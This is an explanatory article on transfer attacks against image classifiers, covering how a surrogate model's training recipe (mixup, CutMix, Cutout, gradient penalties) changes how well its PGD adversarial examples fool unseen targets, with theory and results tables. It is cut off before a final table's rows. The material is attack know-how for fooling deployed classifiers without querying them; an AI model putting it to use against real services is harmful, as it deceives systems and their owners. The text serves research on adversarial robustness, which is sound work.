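# How the training of a surrogate model changes the transferability of its adversarial examples

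## Transfer attacks and how the surrogate's training is varied

A transfer attack fools an image classifier without access to its inner workings. The attacker uses their own classifier, the surrogate model, to find a small change to an image that makes the surrogate mislabel it. The changed image is called an adversarial example. The attacker then submits it to the classifier they want to fool, the target model, which often mislabels it too. An adversarial example's transferability is its ability to fool models other than the one used to create it. Transferability depends on the images, both models, the search method and, sometimes heavily, how the attacker trained the surrogate.

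A transfer attack sends nothing to the target until the adversarial image is finished. Other attacks on closed systems query the target repeatedly and use the scores or labels it returns, which gives the target's owner a run of suspicious queries to notice. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than a hundred published transfer attacks into six classes. Most of these attacks change how the attacker searches for the adversarial image, by stabilizing the gradient, transforming the image before each step, or using a different loss. Others alter the surrogate's computations during the attack or use several surrogates at once. None of the six definitions includes how the attacker trains the surrogate.

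### From the surrogate's gradient to the target

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image and outputs one score per class, which a standard formula turns into probabilities. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier takes in 3,072 numbers and outputs ten. The loss measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

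To make an adversarial example, the attacker needs the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which the attacker has for the surrogate but not for the target. The attacker must also stay within a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to an image, usually per pixel value. Without this limit, the attacker could replace the image with a different one. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

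Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to spend the budget. Each step has the form

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right)$$

where *f* is the surrogate, *y* the correct label, *L* the loss, α the step size, and Π the operation that brings the image back inside the budget. Take a photograph of a cat and the settings that Wang and colleagues use in their benchmark: a budget of 16/255, a step size of 1.6/255 and ten steps. The attacker runs the photograph through the surrogate, computes the loss for the label "cat" and then the input gradient, and keeps only the sign of each entry. Every pixel value with a positive sign goes up by 1.6 levels and every value with a negative sign goes down by 1.6. Under a per-pixel limit this is the move with the largest rise in loss that the gradient can predict, because thousands of tiny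 changes all push the same way. The attacker then clips any value that has strayed more than 16 levels from the original or left the valid range, and computes a fresh gradient at the new image, since the old one no longer quite applies. A pixel value whose sign never flips reaches the limit exactly at the tenth step. Many implementations differ only in starting from a random point inside the budget.

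The attacker then submits the final image to the target. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target predicts anything other than "cat". In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label beforehand, say "truck", and takes steps that lower the loss for that label instead. The attack succeeds only if the target predicts "truck". This is much harder, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for it.

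The attack is computed without using the target, so it transfers only to the extent that changes that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the target's. This depends on how well the two models' input gradients agree (gradient similarity) and on how little the surrogate's gradient changes around the image (smoothness). An attack that succeeds on the surrogate may still fail on the target. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the ten-step attack on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, fooled that network on 99.6% of images. The same images fooled a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a very different design, 7.5% of the time. A single large step fooled the ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of images but fooled the VGG-16 on 54.6%. A longer search can evidently fit the change to peculiarities of the surrogate that the target does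 not share.

### Which images count as successes

The transfer success rate is the percentage of examples crafted on the surrogate that also fool the target. Studies differ on which images they count. Wang and colleagues report the share of all adversarial examples that the target misclassifies. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of surrogate training so far, uses a stricter definition in its theory, which requires both models to label the original image correctly and mislabel the altered one. Some of its measured rates reach 100.0% with a surrogate that mislabels about one clean CIFAR-10 image in twenty, so those images cannot have been counted as failures.

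The choice matters most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a target classifies 940 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those. The success rate over the 940 images is 4.3%. If the target also still misclassifies the other 60 images, the rate over all 1,000 is 10%, even though 60 of those 100 errors were there before the attack. When the success rate is high, the two rates are nearly equal.

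*Defense That Attacks* (2025) instead reports the target's accuracy on adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet validation images, two per class, at a budget of 16, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Subtracting this accuracy from 100 gives the measure that Wang and colleagues use, with images the target misclassifies even without an attack included.

### The recipe as the attacker's choice

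A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers. Its training recipe consists of the training images and any distortion of them, the form of the labels, the loss and any penalties in it, the optimizer, and the length of training. Two networks with the same architecture but different recipes end up with different weights and therefore different input gradients, so attacks on them produce different adversarial examples. For this reason, *The Scissors Effect* (2026), a study of when random resizing during the attack helps or hurts transfer, lists architecture and recipe in separate columns. It lists WRN-28-10 under two recipes, a semi-supervised one and one that adds images from a diffusion model.

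An attacker can choose how to train the surrogate but not the target, whose training recipe they usually don't know. The surrogate only needs to produce adversarial examples that transfer well, so it can be too inaccurate or too easily attacked to deploy. The attacker can also train several surrogates and test each one's adversarial examples on the others before attacking the target. An attacker who downloads a ready-made model is also choosing a training recipe, perhaps without realizing it, and that recipe was most likely picked for accuracy.

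A more accurate model is not always a better surrogate, even though two models that learn a task well might be expected to learn similar things. When Zhang and colleagues trained a surrogate with heavy use of CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another and mixes the labels to match, its CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.9%, but the success rate of its adversarial examples against one target fell from 79.9% to 19.5%. Penalizing large input gradients instead lowered accuracy to 92.8% and raised the success rate against the same target to 96.0%. They also found that adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples, improves a surrogate when the training perturbations are small and makes it worse when they are large.

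A surrogate's own resistance to attack does not clearly predict how well its adversarial examples transfer, either. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and draws one model at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations between this accuracy and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5 across attacks, and the study concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. With ten models, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with either no relation or a fairly strong one, so I would read this as a failure to find a simple rule. *Defense That Attacks* does report a clear difference between adversarially trained and ordinary surrogates, but that is a different comparison from ranking defended models among themselves. Published models also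 tend to differ in architecture, data and training recipe together, so isolating the effect of the recipe requires holding the other two fixed.

### The experiment of Zhang and colleagues

Zhang and colleagues used two data sets. On CIFAR-10, every surrogate was a ResNet18, a small convolutional network, which they trained from scratch for 200 passes over the data. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 224-by-224-pixel images, every surrogate was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, which they fine-tuned for 50 passes. Only the method under study differed between surrogates. Each data set had four targets, all with architectures different from the surrogate's. In the main comparison, the targets had standard training, meaning the baseline recipe without the augmentation or penalty under study.

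They attacked with PGD at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, both untargeted and targeted, and repeated each setting with three random seeds. They varied each augmentation and each penalty over five strengths. For example, the probability of applying CutMix to a training image ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. They capped the penalty strengths to keep accuracy above 90%, which prevents models that clearly fail at classification from distorting the comparison.

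The baseline surrogates, with standard training, reached 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on ImageNette. Their transfer success rates, in percent, are the reference points for every other recipe in the study:

| Data set | Target | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 54.3 | 79.9 | 92.8 | 39.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 42.3 | 71.4 | 90.6 | 32.7 |
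| CIFAR-10 | InceptionV3 | 53.6 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 70.7 | 93.0 | 98.6 | 68.8 |
| ImageNette | VGG16 | 11.2 | 28.7 | 61.7 | 10.4 |
| ImageNette | DenseNet121 | 17.5 | 42.7 | 81.4 | 19.6 |
| ImageNette | MobileNetV2 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 49.3 | 4.2 |
| ImageNette | Xception | 8.7 | 18.5 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

In some table cells, the success rate is too close to 0% or 100% to change much in one direction. Against DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, even a perfect surrogate could gain only 1.4 points, so improvements are easiest to see at small budgets or in targeted attacks. On ImageNette at 4/255, the rate is 7.6%, so it can fall by at most 7.6 points.

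Results also vary with the random seed alone. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the baseline's error bar is 3.4 points against ResNet50 and 3.5 against VGG16. Zhang and colleagues shade a result as better or worse if it differs from the baseline by more than 0.2 points, a threshold far smaller than those error bars. A gap of two or three points in a single cell is therefore weak evidence of a difference, though the same gap across many targets and budgets would be stronger evidence. The main tables show each augmentation at its weakest and strongest settings but each penalty at only one of its five strengths, so a ranking of the penalties may partly reflect which strengths the tables show.

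The CIFAR-10 and ImageNette halves of the experiment differ in image size, surrogate architecture and whether training began from scratch. If a recipe helps on CIFAR-10 but helps less on ImageNette, the experiment doesn't show which of these differences is responsible. The surrogate and target were also trained on the same data set, an advantage that an attacker on a real service may not have.

Absolute transfer rates are hard to compare between studies either. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both attacked a VGG16 from a ResNet50 at 16/255 and got 61.7% and 36.5% respectively, but they used different images and different numbers of classes. Rates also depend on the attack within a single study. When Zhang and colleagues replaced PGD with AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 baseline's rate at 8/255 dropped from 79.9% to 62.9% against ResNet50 and from 71.4% to 54.5% against VGG16. The informative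 comparison is between a recipe and the baseline under the same attack, target and budget.

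## Smoothness and gradient similarity in theory

Training changes many properties of a surrogate that could affect transfer. Two of them, gradient similarity and smoothness, have exact definitions, and since 2021 researchers have used them to prove limits on how often an attack transfers. The proofs show why these properties should matter, but the limits are far too loose to predict a success rate.

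Write F for the surrogate, G for the target, and $L_F(x,y)$ and $L_G(x,y)$ for their losses on an image *x* with label *y*. The gradient similarity of the two models on that image is the cosine of the angle between their input gradients:

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L_G(x,y)}{\|\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\|_2\;\|\nabla_x L_G(x,y)\|_2}$$

S is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on how steep either loss is, because the gradients' lengths cancel. Researchers usually report the average of S over many images. The lower bound that follows uses $\underline{S}$, the lowest value on any image, which can be much smaller than the average.

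Smoothness concerns one model at a time. In 2021 Yang, Li and colleagues, in *TRS*, a paper about making groups of models resist transfer attacks, called a model β-smooth if, for every label and every pair of images,

$$\|\nabla_x L_F(x_1,y)-\nabla_x L_F(x_2,y)\|_2\le\beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|_2$$

β limits how fast the input gradient can change as the image changes, and β = 0 means the gradient is the same everywhere. Zhang and colleagues replaced this global limit with a quantity they could measure. At each clean image, they take the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and find its dominant eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. They write $\sigma_F$ for the average over images and $\overline\sigma_F$ for the highest value on any image. Smaller values of β, $\sigma_F$ and $\overline\sigma_F$ all indicate a smoother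 loss.

An attacker can compute $\sigma_F$ from the surrogate alone, but not S, which also involves the target's gradient.

### Why a step along the surrogate's gradient works

Suppose the attacker changes the image by a small step δ. Taylor's theorem gives the target's loss at the new image:

$$L_G(x+\delta,y)=L_G(x,y)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L_G(x,y)+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Here H is the target's Hessian at some point between the old image and the new one. Now let the step have length ε and point along the surrogate's gradient, so that δ = ε*u*, where *u* is that gradient scaled to length 1. The change in the target's loss becomes

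$$L_G(x+\delta,y)-L_G(x,y)=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_G(x,y)\|_2\,S(x,y)+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,u^{\top}Hu$$

The first term equals the similarity S times the gain from a step along the target's own gradient, so it is positive whenever S is positive. For small steps, the surrogate's gradient therefore works as a less efficient substitute for the target's.

Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of a ResNet18 surrogate and a VGG16 target on CIFAR-10, both with standard training. This corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees, which is much closer alignment than chance would usually produce in 3,072 dimensions. The cosine between a fixed direction and a random one typically has a magnitude of about 1/√3072, or 0.018, and is as likely to be negative as positive. The measured average is positive and nearly eight times as large.

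A budget of 8/255 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to about 1.74. A step of that length along the surrogate's gradient moves the image about 0.25 along the target's gradient. A random step of the same length moves it about 0.03, and half the time in the wrong direction. An attacker with full access to the target could get the same first-order gain as the surrogate step with a step one-seventh as long.

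Such an inefficient step can still succeed because ordinary classifiers are easy to fool directly. Yang and colleagues attacked two conventionally boosted ensembles with full access, and 50 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) reduced their accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 2%. An attacker allowed 8/255 can therefore succeed even if most of the perturbation does not help fool the target.

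The curvature term in the expansion grows with the square of ε, so it grows faster than the first-order term as the budget rises. Suppose, for illustration, that the target gradient has length 1, the cosine is 0.141 and the largest curvature is 0.1. At 4/255, the first-order gain is 0.12 and the curvature term is at most 0.04. At 16/255, the gain is 0.49, but the curvature term can reach 0.60 and could cancel it completely. Curvature can also help the attacker if the loss bends upwards along the step, but a guarantee has to allow for the case where it bends downwards.

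That calculation involves the target's curvature, which the attacker can't change. The surrogate's curvature matters because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. After the attack moves a total distance of ε, the surrogate's gradient may differ from the original by up to βε. If the surrogate is sharply curved, its later gradients may be very different from the one that agreed with the target's at the start. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that the surrogate must be smoother for agreement at the original image to extend over a larger region, whereas at very small budgets almost nothing matters except the initial direction.

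### The lower bound, term by term

Yang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a guaranteed minimum for the transfer probability. Zhang and colleagues adapted it in 2024, with separate curvature limits for the surrogate and the target, and later corrected an error in their proof that Yuhang Zhou had pointed out. For an untargeted attack with a perturbation of length at most ε, the proof gives

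$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\ge(1-\alpha)-(\gamma_F+\gamma_G)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-c_F(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_G}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$$

where "transfer" has the strict meaning, with both models right before the attack and wrong after it. The two constants are

$$c_F=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}L_F(x+\delta,y')-L_F(x,y)-\overline\sigma_F\,\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\|_2}$$

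$$c_G=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}L_G(x+\delta,y')-L_G(x,y)+\overline\sigma_G\,\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x L_G(x,y)\|_2}$$

They look forbidding but have a simple reading as distances along the two gradients:

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect of a higher value on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| $1-\alpha$ | Minimum probability that the altered image fools the surrogate | Raises it |
| $\gamma_F,\ \gamma_G$ | Error rates of surrogate and target on clean images | Lowers it |
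| $c_F$ | Distance along the surrogate's gradient that any perturbation must cover to fool the surrogate | Raises it |
| $c_G$ | Distance along the target's gradient that is certain to fool the target | Lowers it |
| $\underline{S}$ | Lowest gradient similarity on any image | Raises it |

The proof starts from an attack that has fooled the surrogate, so the perturbation has covered at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient. By the law of cosines, two unit vectors with cosine S are √(2 − 2S) apart, which is where the square root comes from. A perturbation of length ε therefore covers at most ε√(2 − 2S) less distance along the target's gradient than along the surrogate's. A version of Markov's inequality then uses the average distance along the target's gradient to limit the probability of falling short of $c_G$. Finally, the proof subtracts the chances that either model was wrong before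 the attack or that the attack failed on the surrogate.

The surrogate's smoothness enters the bound only through the fraction containing $c_F$, which comes from the last step of the proof. A smaller $\overline\sigma_F$ makes $c_F$ larger, which raises the bound if nothing else changes. The original bound of Yang and colleagues has the same structure, with β in place of both curvature limits. In its targeted version, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label, so the signs of $c_F$ and $c_G$ flip.

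### Whether the lower bound gives any information

Take the most favourable case, in which the attack always fools the surrogate and neither model makes errors on clean images. The bound then reduces to

$$\frac{c_F-c_G-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}}{\varepsilon-c_G}$$

A perturbation of length ε can't move an input more than ε in any direction, so $c_F$ is at most ε. With $c_F=ε$ and $c_G=0$, the theorem's lower bound on the transfer probability is 1 − √(2 − 2S). Setting S to 0.141, the average cosine similarity, gives −0.31, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative. The theorem requires the lowest similarity, so the true bound is even lower. A cosine of 0.018, typical of a random direction, gives −0.40. The measured success rate for this pair of architectures at 8/255 was 71.4%.

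A negative $c_G$ could in principle make the bound positive, but only if the attack already works on practically every image. Suppose the target still labels one adversarial image correctly. Then every wrong label has a probability of at most one half on that image, and a loss of at least 0.69. If the target gave the correct label more than half the probability on the clean version, its loss there was below 0.69, which makes $c_G$ positive. When $c_G$ is positive, the bound can exceed zero only if the similarity exceeds 0.5 on every image, meaning an angle below 60 degrees. The highest average similarity that Zhang and colleagues report between ResNet18 surrogates and VGG16 targets, across all their training methods, is 0.224.

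The value assumed for $c_F$ was also generous. PGD often makes the surrogate nearly certain of a wrong label, so the loss on that label is close to zero. If the surrogate's clean loss plus the curvature term exceeds that small loss for even one image, $c_F$ is zero or negative, and the bound is then at most −1.31. This also undermines both papers' summary of the bound as C − k√(1 − S) with positive constants C and k. When α, the error rates and $c_G$ are near zero, C is roughly $c_F/\varepsilon$, which a strong attack tends to make zero or negative. More similarity still raises the bound, but from a value already below zero.

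The bound is so weak because it allows for the worst perturbation direction, which lies along the difference between the two gradients. A step along the surrogate's gradient moves 0.141ε along the target's, but the inequality in the proof guarantees only −0.31ε. A sharper inequality would improve the guarantee in that ideal case but in few others. When the gradients are 82 degrees apart, tilting the step 8 degrees away from the target's gradient removes all the first-order gain. PGD's sign step tilts much more. If the entries of a gradient are normally distributed, the vector of their signs lies about 37 degrees from it. Transfer presumably works in practice because this tilt is unrelated to the target's gradient, whereas the proof has to allow for a tilt directly away from it.

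Zhang and colleagues define $\overline\sigma_F$ and $\overline\sigma_G$ only at clean images, but their proof needs these limits to hold along the whole step to the altered image, because the Taylor expansion involves curvature somewhere between the two. The global β avoids this problem, but ResNet18 and VGG16 normally use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. The input gradient can therefore jump as well, so strictly speaking no finite β exists.

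The difference between curvature at a point and around it affects robustness in practice. Yang and colleagues trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 to have small input gradients at the training images and dissimilar gradients across its members. Its accuracy under PGD was 15.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.01. When they instead penalized the largest gradient they could find in a neighbourhood of each image, accuracy was 50.5%.

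### Why smoothness works in both directions

Yang and colleagues also proved a maximum for the transfer probability:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\le\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{L_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

In the numerator, $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the two models' average losses on clean images, so the maximum is lower when the models are accurate and confident. $B$ is the greatest length of either model's input gradient, and $\overline{S}$ is the highest similarity on any image. For an untargeted attack, $L_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to a wrong label on a clean image. For a targeted attack, it is the smallest loss on the attacker's chosen label.

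The square root here comes from pointing the perturbation halfway between the two gradients, which is the best compromise because a single perturbation can't go all the way along both. It would then achieve about 76% of the full distance along each gradient with a cosine of 0.141, and 71% if the gradients were perpendicular. So some directions raise both losses even when the gradients are perpendicular, but the attacker can't find them from the surrogate alone.

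The theorem applies only when the denominator is positive, which requires a small budget. Suppose an untargeted attack fools one of the models on an image that the model had labelled correctly with near-certainty. The loss on the correct label has then risen from about zero to at least 0.69 within a distance of ε, so εB is at least 0.69. With $\overline{S}$ no lower than 0.141, the subtracted gradient term is at least 1.2. The denominator can then be positive only if neither model gives any wrong label more than about 30% probability on any clean image. A network that mislabels one CIFAR-10 image in twenty will almost certainly fail this condition. The upper bound is therefore as uninformative as the lower one at the budgets used in the transfer experiments.

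Lower β raises the guaranteed minimum, through $c_F$ and $c_G$, but also reduces the maximum by enlarging the denominator of the upper bound. These effects are consistent because both come from curvature. Curvature can make the losses behave differently from what the gradients at the clean image predict, so allowing for it lowers the guaranteed minimum and raises the maximum. With less curvature, both allowances shrink and gradient similarity has more control over the outcome. Smoothness therefore favours transfer when the gradients agree and works against it when they are perpendicular.

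This explains how the same theory could serve opposite purposes. Yang and colleagues wanted to stop adversarial examples from transferring between the members of an ensemble, so they trained the members to be smooth and have perpendicular gradients. They warned that perpendicular gradients alone are not enough, because two jagged decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close while their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere.

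Their results on CIFAR-10 fit this. Attacks at a budget of 0.04 transferred between members of an ordinary three-model ensemble 97% to 99% of the time. An earlier method that penalized only gradient similarity reduced this to between 69% and 82%, and their own method reduced it to between 15% and 32%. Attacks computed on any member of their ensemble still fooled that member, so the members had not simply become hard to fool. Controlling smoothness and similarity is evidently not the only way to limit transfer, since DVERGE, which uses neither penalty and trains each member on features that mislead the others, reduced the rate to between 13% and 15%.

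Zhang and colleagues instead wanted a surrogate that is smooth and whose gradients agree with the target's. Neither bound guarantees that a smoother surrogate will transfer better if smoothing also makes its gradients less similar to the target's.

Work from 2025 measures the same two ideas differently. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves an upper limit on the attacker's expected loss across a population of possible targets. The limit depends on the worst loss across the surrogates in a small region around the adversarial example, and on the discrepancy between the surrogate and target populations. Flatness therefore matters at the adversarial example and no longer at the clean image. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* bounds the error of attacks that use several surrogates in terms of the surrogates'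 Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random labels. It recommends using more surrogates, making them more diverse, and reducing their complexity where they overfit. Both results concern collections of models, so they give less direct guidance on training a single surrogate.

### The tradeoff as a hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues first noticed a tradeoff between smoothness and similarity in surrogates trained against small adversarial perturbations. As the perturbations used in training grow from zero, these surrogates gain smoothness quickly and lose similarity slowly, so transfer improves at first and declines once smoothness stops increasing.

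From this they conjectured that the balance between the two properties largely determines how well a surrogate's adversarial examples transfer, provided the surrogate is accurate and the attack reliably fools it. These conditions account for the other surrogate terms in the lower bound, α and $\gamma_F$. The bound can't prove the conjecture because it is negative at realistic similarities, so support has to come from measurements, including the regressions they ran across their surrogates.

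Some training methods increase smoothness but reduce gradient similarity, though no theorem requires this tradeoff, and a method might improve or damage both. One proposed explanation for the drop in similarity is that training on altered data turns a surrogate's gradients away from those of a target trained on unaltered data. If that is right, a penalty that leaves the images and labels unchanged could make the surrogate smoother with a smaller loss of similarity.

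The conjecture also implies that the best surrogate depends on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, the first-order term dominates, so an attacker should give up little similarity for extra smoothness. At 16/255, giving up similarity for smoothness should be more worthwhile. With the same target and attack, one surrogate might therefore beat another at a small budget and lose to it at a large one.

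This is hard to apply because the attacker can't measure similarity to an unknown target. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring it between the attacker's own models instead, because angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients is at most the sum of their angles to any third model's gradient. At realistic angles, this guarantees very little. If the surrogate's gradient is 60 degrees from the third model's, and the third model's is 82 degrees from the target's, the surrogate's and target's gradients could be 142 degrees apart and largely oppose each other. Similarity among the attacker's own models can help predict similarity to the target, but only experiments on separate targets can show how reliably.

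## Mixup, CutMix and Cutout

Altering the training images can make a classifier more accurate with little extra compute. Mixup blends two images, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and Cutout blanks out part of an image. All three are common in training recipes, so a model that an attacker downloads may well have been trained on such images. Zhang and colleagues found that heavy use of mixup, CutMix or Cutout made surrogates more accurate but made their adversarial examples transfer less often.

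### How each method changes an image and its label

Take a training image $x_A$ with label $y_A$, where the label is a list of probabilities with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Mixup and CutMix also need a second image $x_B$ with label $y_B$, which the training program picks at random. The network then trains on a new image $\tilde x$ with a new label $\tilde y$. For mixup these are

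$$\tilde x=\lambda x_A+(1-\lambda)x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

for CutMix

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

and for Cutout

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A,\qquad \tilde y=y_A$$

Here λ is the share of the first image, *M* is a mask of ones and zeros with the height and width of the image, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) drew λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely when α = 1. In *CutMix*, Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) used α = 1 and cut a box whose sides are √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so it covers a fraction 1 − λ of the image's area. In *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, DeVries and Taylor (2017) set a square of fixed size to zero at a random position. They had already shifted the pixel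 values to average zero, so the square takes on the average colour of the data set.

Suppose $x_A$ is a 32-by-32 photograph of a dog, $x_B$ is one of a cat, and λ is 0.75. The CutMix box then measures 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, and Cutout can use a square of the same size. If a pixel value is 200 in the dog photograph and 80 at the same place in the cat photograph, the three methods give:

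| Method | Value inside the square | Value outside the square | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup (no square) | 170 | 170 | dog 0.75, cat 0.25 |
| CutMix | 80 | 200 | dog 0.75, cat 0.25 |
| Cutout | data set average | 200 | dog 1 |

An attacker can also mix images while computing the adversarial example, but this leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged. *Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability* (Wang and Yin, 2023) uses this approach to improve transfer.

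### Why accuracy rises

A large network can memorize its training images, and mixup makes this harder because nearly every blend is new. The blended labels also train the network to change its predicted probabilities evenly along the line from one image to another. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues argue that this removes needless swings in the predictions between training images. In one test, they replaced 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. At the end of training, the test error was 73.9% with standard training and 30.9% with mixup at α = 32. With correct labels and α = 1, mixup reduced the error of a ResNet-18 from 5.6% to 4.2%.

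Most of that gain depends on mixing the labels. When the same team blended the images but kept only the dominant image's label, the error fell from 5.53% to 5.17%, compared with 4.24% when they mixed the labels too. Weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, was low in these runs. When it was higher, blending only the images raised the error from 5.18% to 5.72%.

Mixed labels also keep the training loss from approaching zero, as it can in ordinary training. An equal blend of a dog and a cat is labelled half dog and half cat, so even the best prediction leaves some loss. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) gives a minimum mixup loss of 0.45 for ten classes.

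Cutout hides a square of each training image. If the square covers a dog's head, the network has to recognize the dog from its legs or its surroundings, so it learns to use more of the image. DeVries and Taylor reduced the CIFAR-10 error of a ResNet18 from 4.72% to 3.99% with 16-by-16-pixel squares. When they varied the size of the square with a larger network, accuracy rose up to about that size, then declined, eventually below the accuracy without Cutout.

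CutMix also hides part of the first image, but it fills the gap with pixels the network can learn from. Yun and colleagues compared the three methods on PyramidNet-200, a large network. Its CIFAR-10 error was 3.85% without any of them, 3.10% with Cutout, 3.09% with mixup and 2.88% with CutMix.

### Transfer from the more accurate surrogates

Zhang and colleagues (2024) altered 10% of the training images in the weakest versions of mixup and CutMix, and 90% in the strongest. For Cutout, they varied the maximum side of the hidden region from 8 to 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 80 to 160 pixels on the 224-pixel images of ImageNette, so the strongest version could hide about half of an image.

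The table gives test accuracy and transfer success rates in percent at a budget of 8/255. The target is ResNet50 for CIFAR-10 and DenseNet121 for ImageNette.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 untargeted | CIFAR-10 targeted | ImageNette accuracy | ImageNette untargeted | ImageNette targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4 | 79.9 | 39.4 | 96.7 | 42.7 | 19.6 |
| Mixup, weak | 95.0 | 57.1 | 17.0 | 97.1 | 22.7 | 7.3 |
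| Mixup, strong | 96.1 | 31.3 | 6.1 | 97.6 | 12.0 | 1.1 |
| CutMix, weak | 95.5 | 46.4 | 10.7 | 97.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 |
| CutMix, strong | 95.9 | 19.5 | 2.8 | 97.7 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| Cutout, weak | 95.1 | 78.7 | 35.8 | 96.9 | 40.5 | 18.2 |
| Cutout, strong | 95.8 | 63.9 | 17.4 | 97.0 | 34.5 | 14.9 |

Even a little mixing greatly reduces transferability. Weak CutMix alters only one image in ten, yet it reduced the untargeted rate on CIFAR-10 by 33.5 points, and weak mixup reduced it by 22.8. Quadrupling the attack's budget did not make up for the effect of strong CutMix, whose rate against ResNet50 was 29.4% at 16/255, compared with 54.3% for the baseline at 4/255. The pattern was similar across the four CIFAR-10 targets. At 8/255, strong CutMix gave rates between 15.7% and 22.6%, compared with 71.4% to 93.0% for the baseline.

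Weak Cutout's rate against ResNet50 was 1.2 points below the baseline, well within the variation between random seeds, and at 16/255 its rate was slightly above the baseline against all four CIFAR-10 targets. Only strong Cutout clearly reduced transferability on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, strong Cutout lowered the rate by 8.2 points against DenseNet121 but by only 1.0 against MobileNetV2.

Transfer fell proportionally more for targeted attacks than for untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, the weak CutMix surrogate kept 58% of the baseline's untargeted rate but only 27% of its targeted rate. One would expect this if the surrogate's gradient is a poorer guide to the target, since a targeted attack leaves less room for error.

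The accuracy figures come from a single random seed, so Cutout's gain of 0.2 points on ImageNette could easily be due to chance. The gains on CIFAR-10 were larger, and strong mixup removed nearly a third of the baseline's errors. Strong mixup and strong CutMix also had the smallest gaps between training and test accuracy there. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against a general rule that surrogates which generalize better also transfer better.

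### Smaller losses on ImageNet

An earlier experiment found the same direction of effect on the full ImageNet data set, with its thousand classes, but much smaller losses. Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022), in *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, trained ResNet18 surrogates with each method and attacked nine public models at a budget of 16/255. Three of the targets had normal training, and the other six had some defence against adversarial examples. The success rates, in percent, were:

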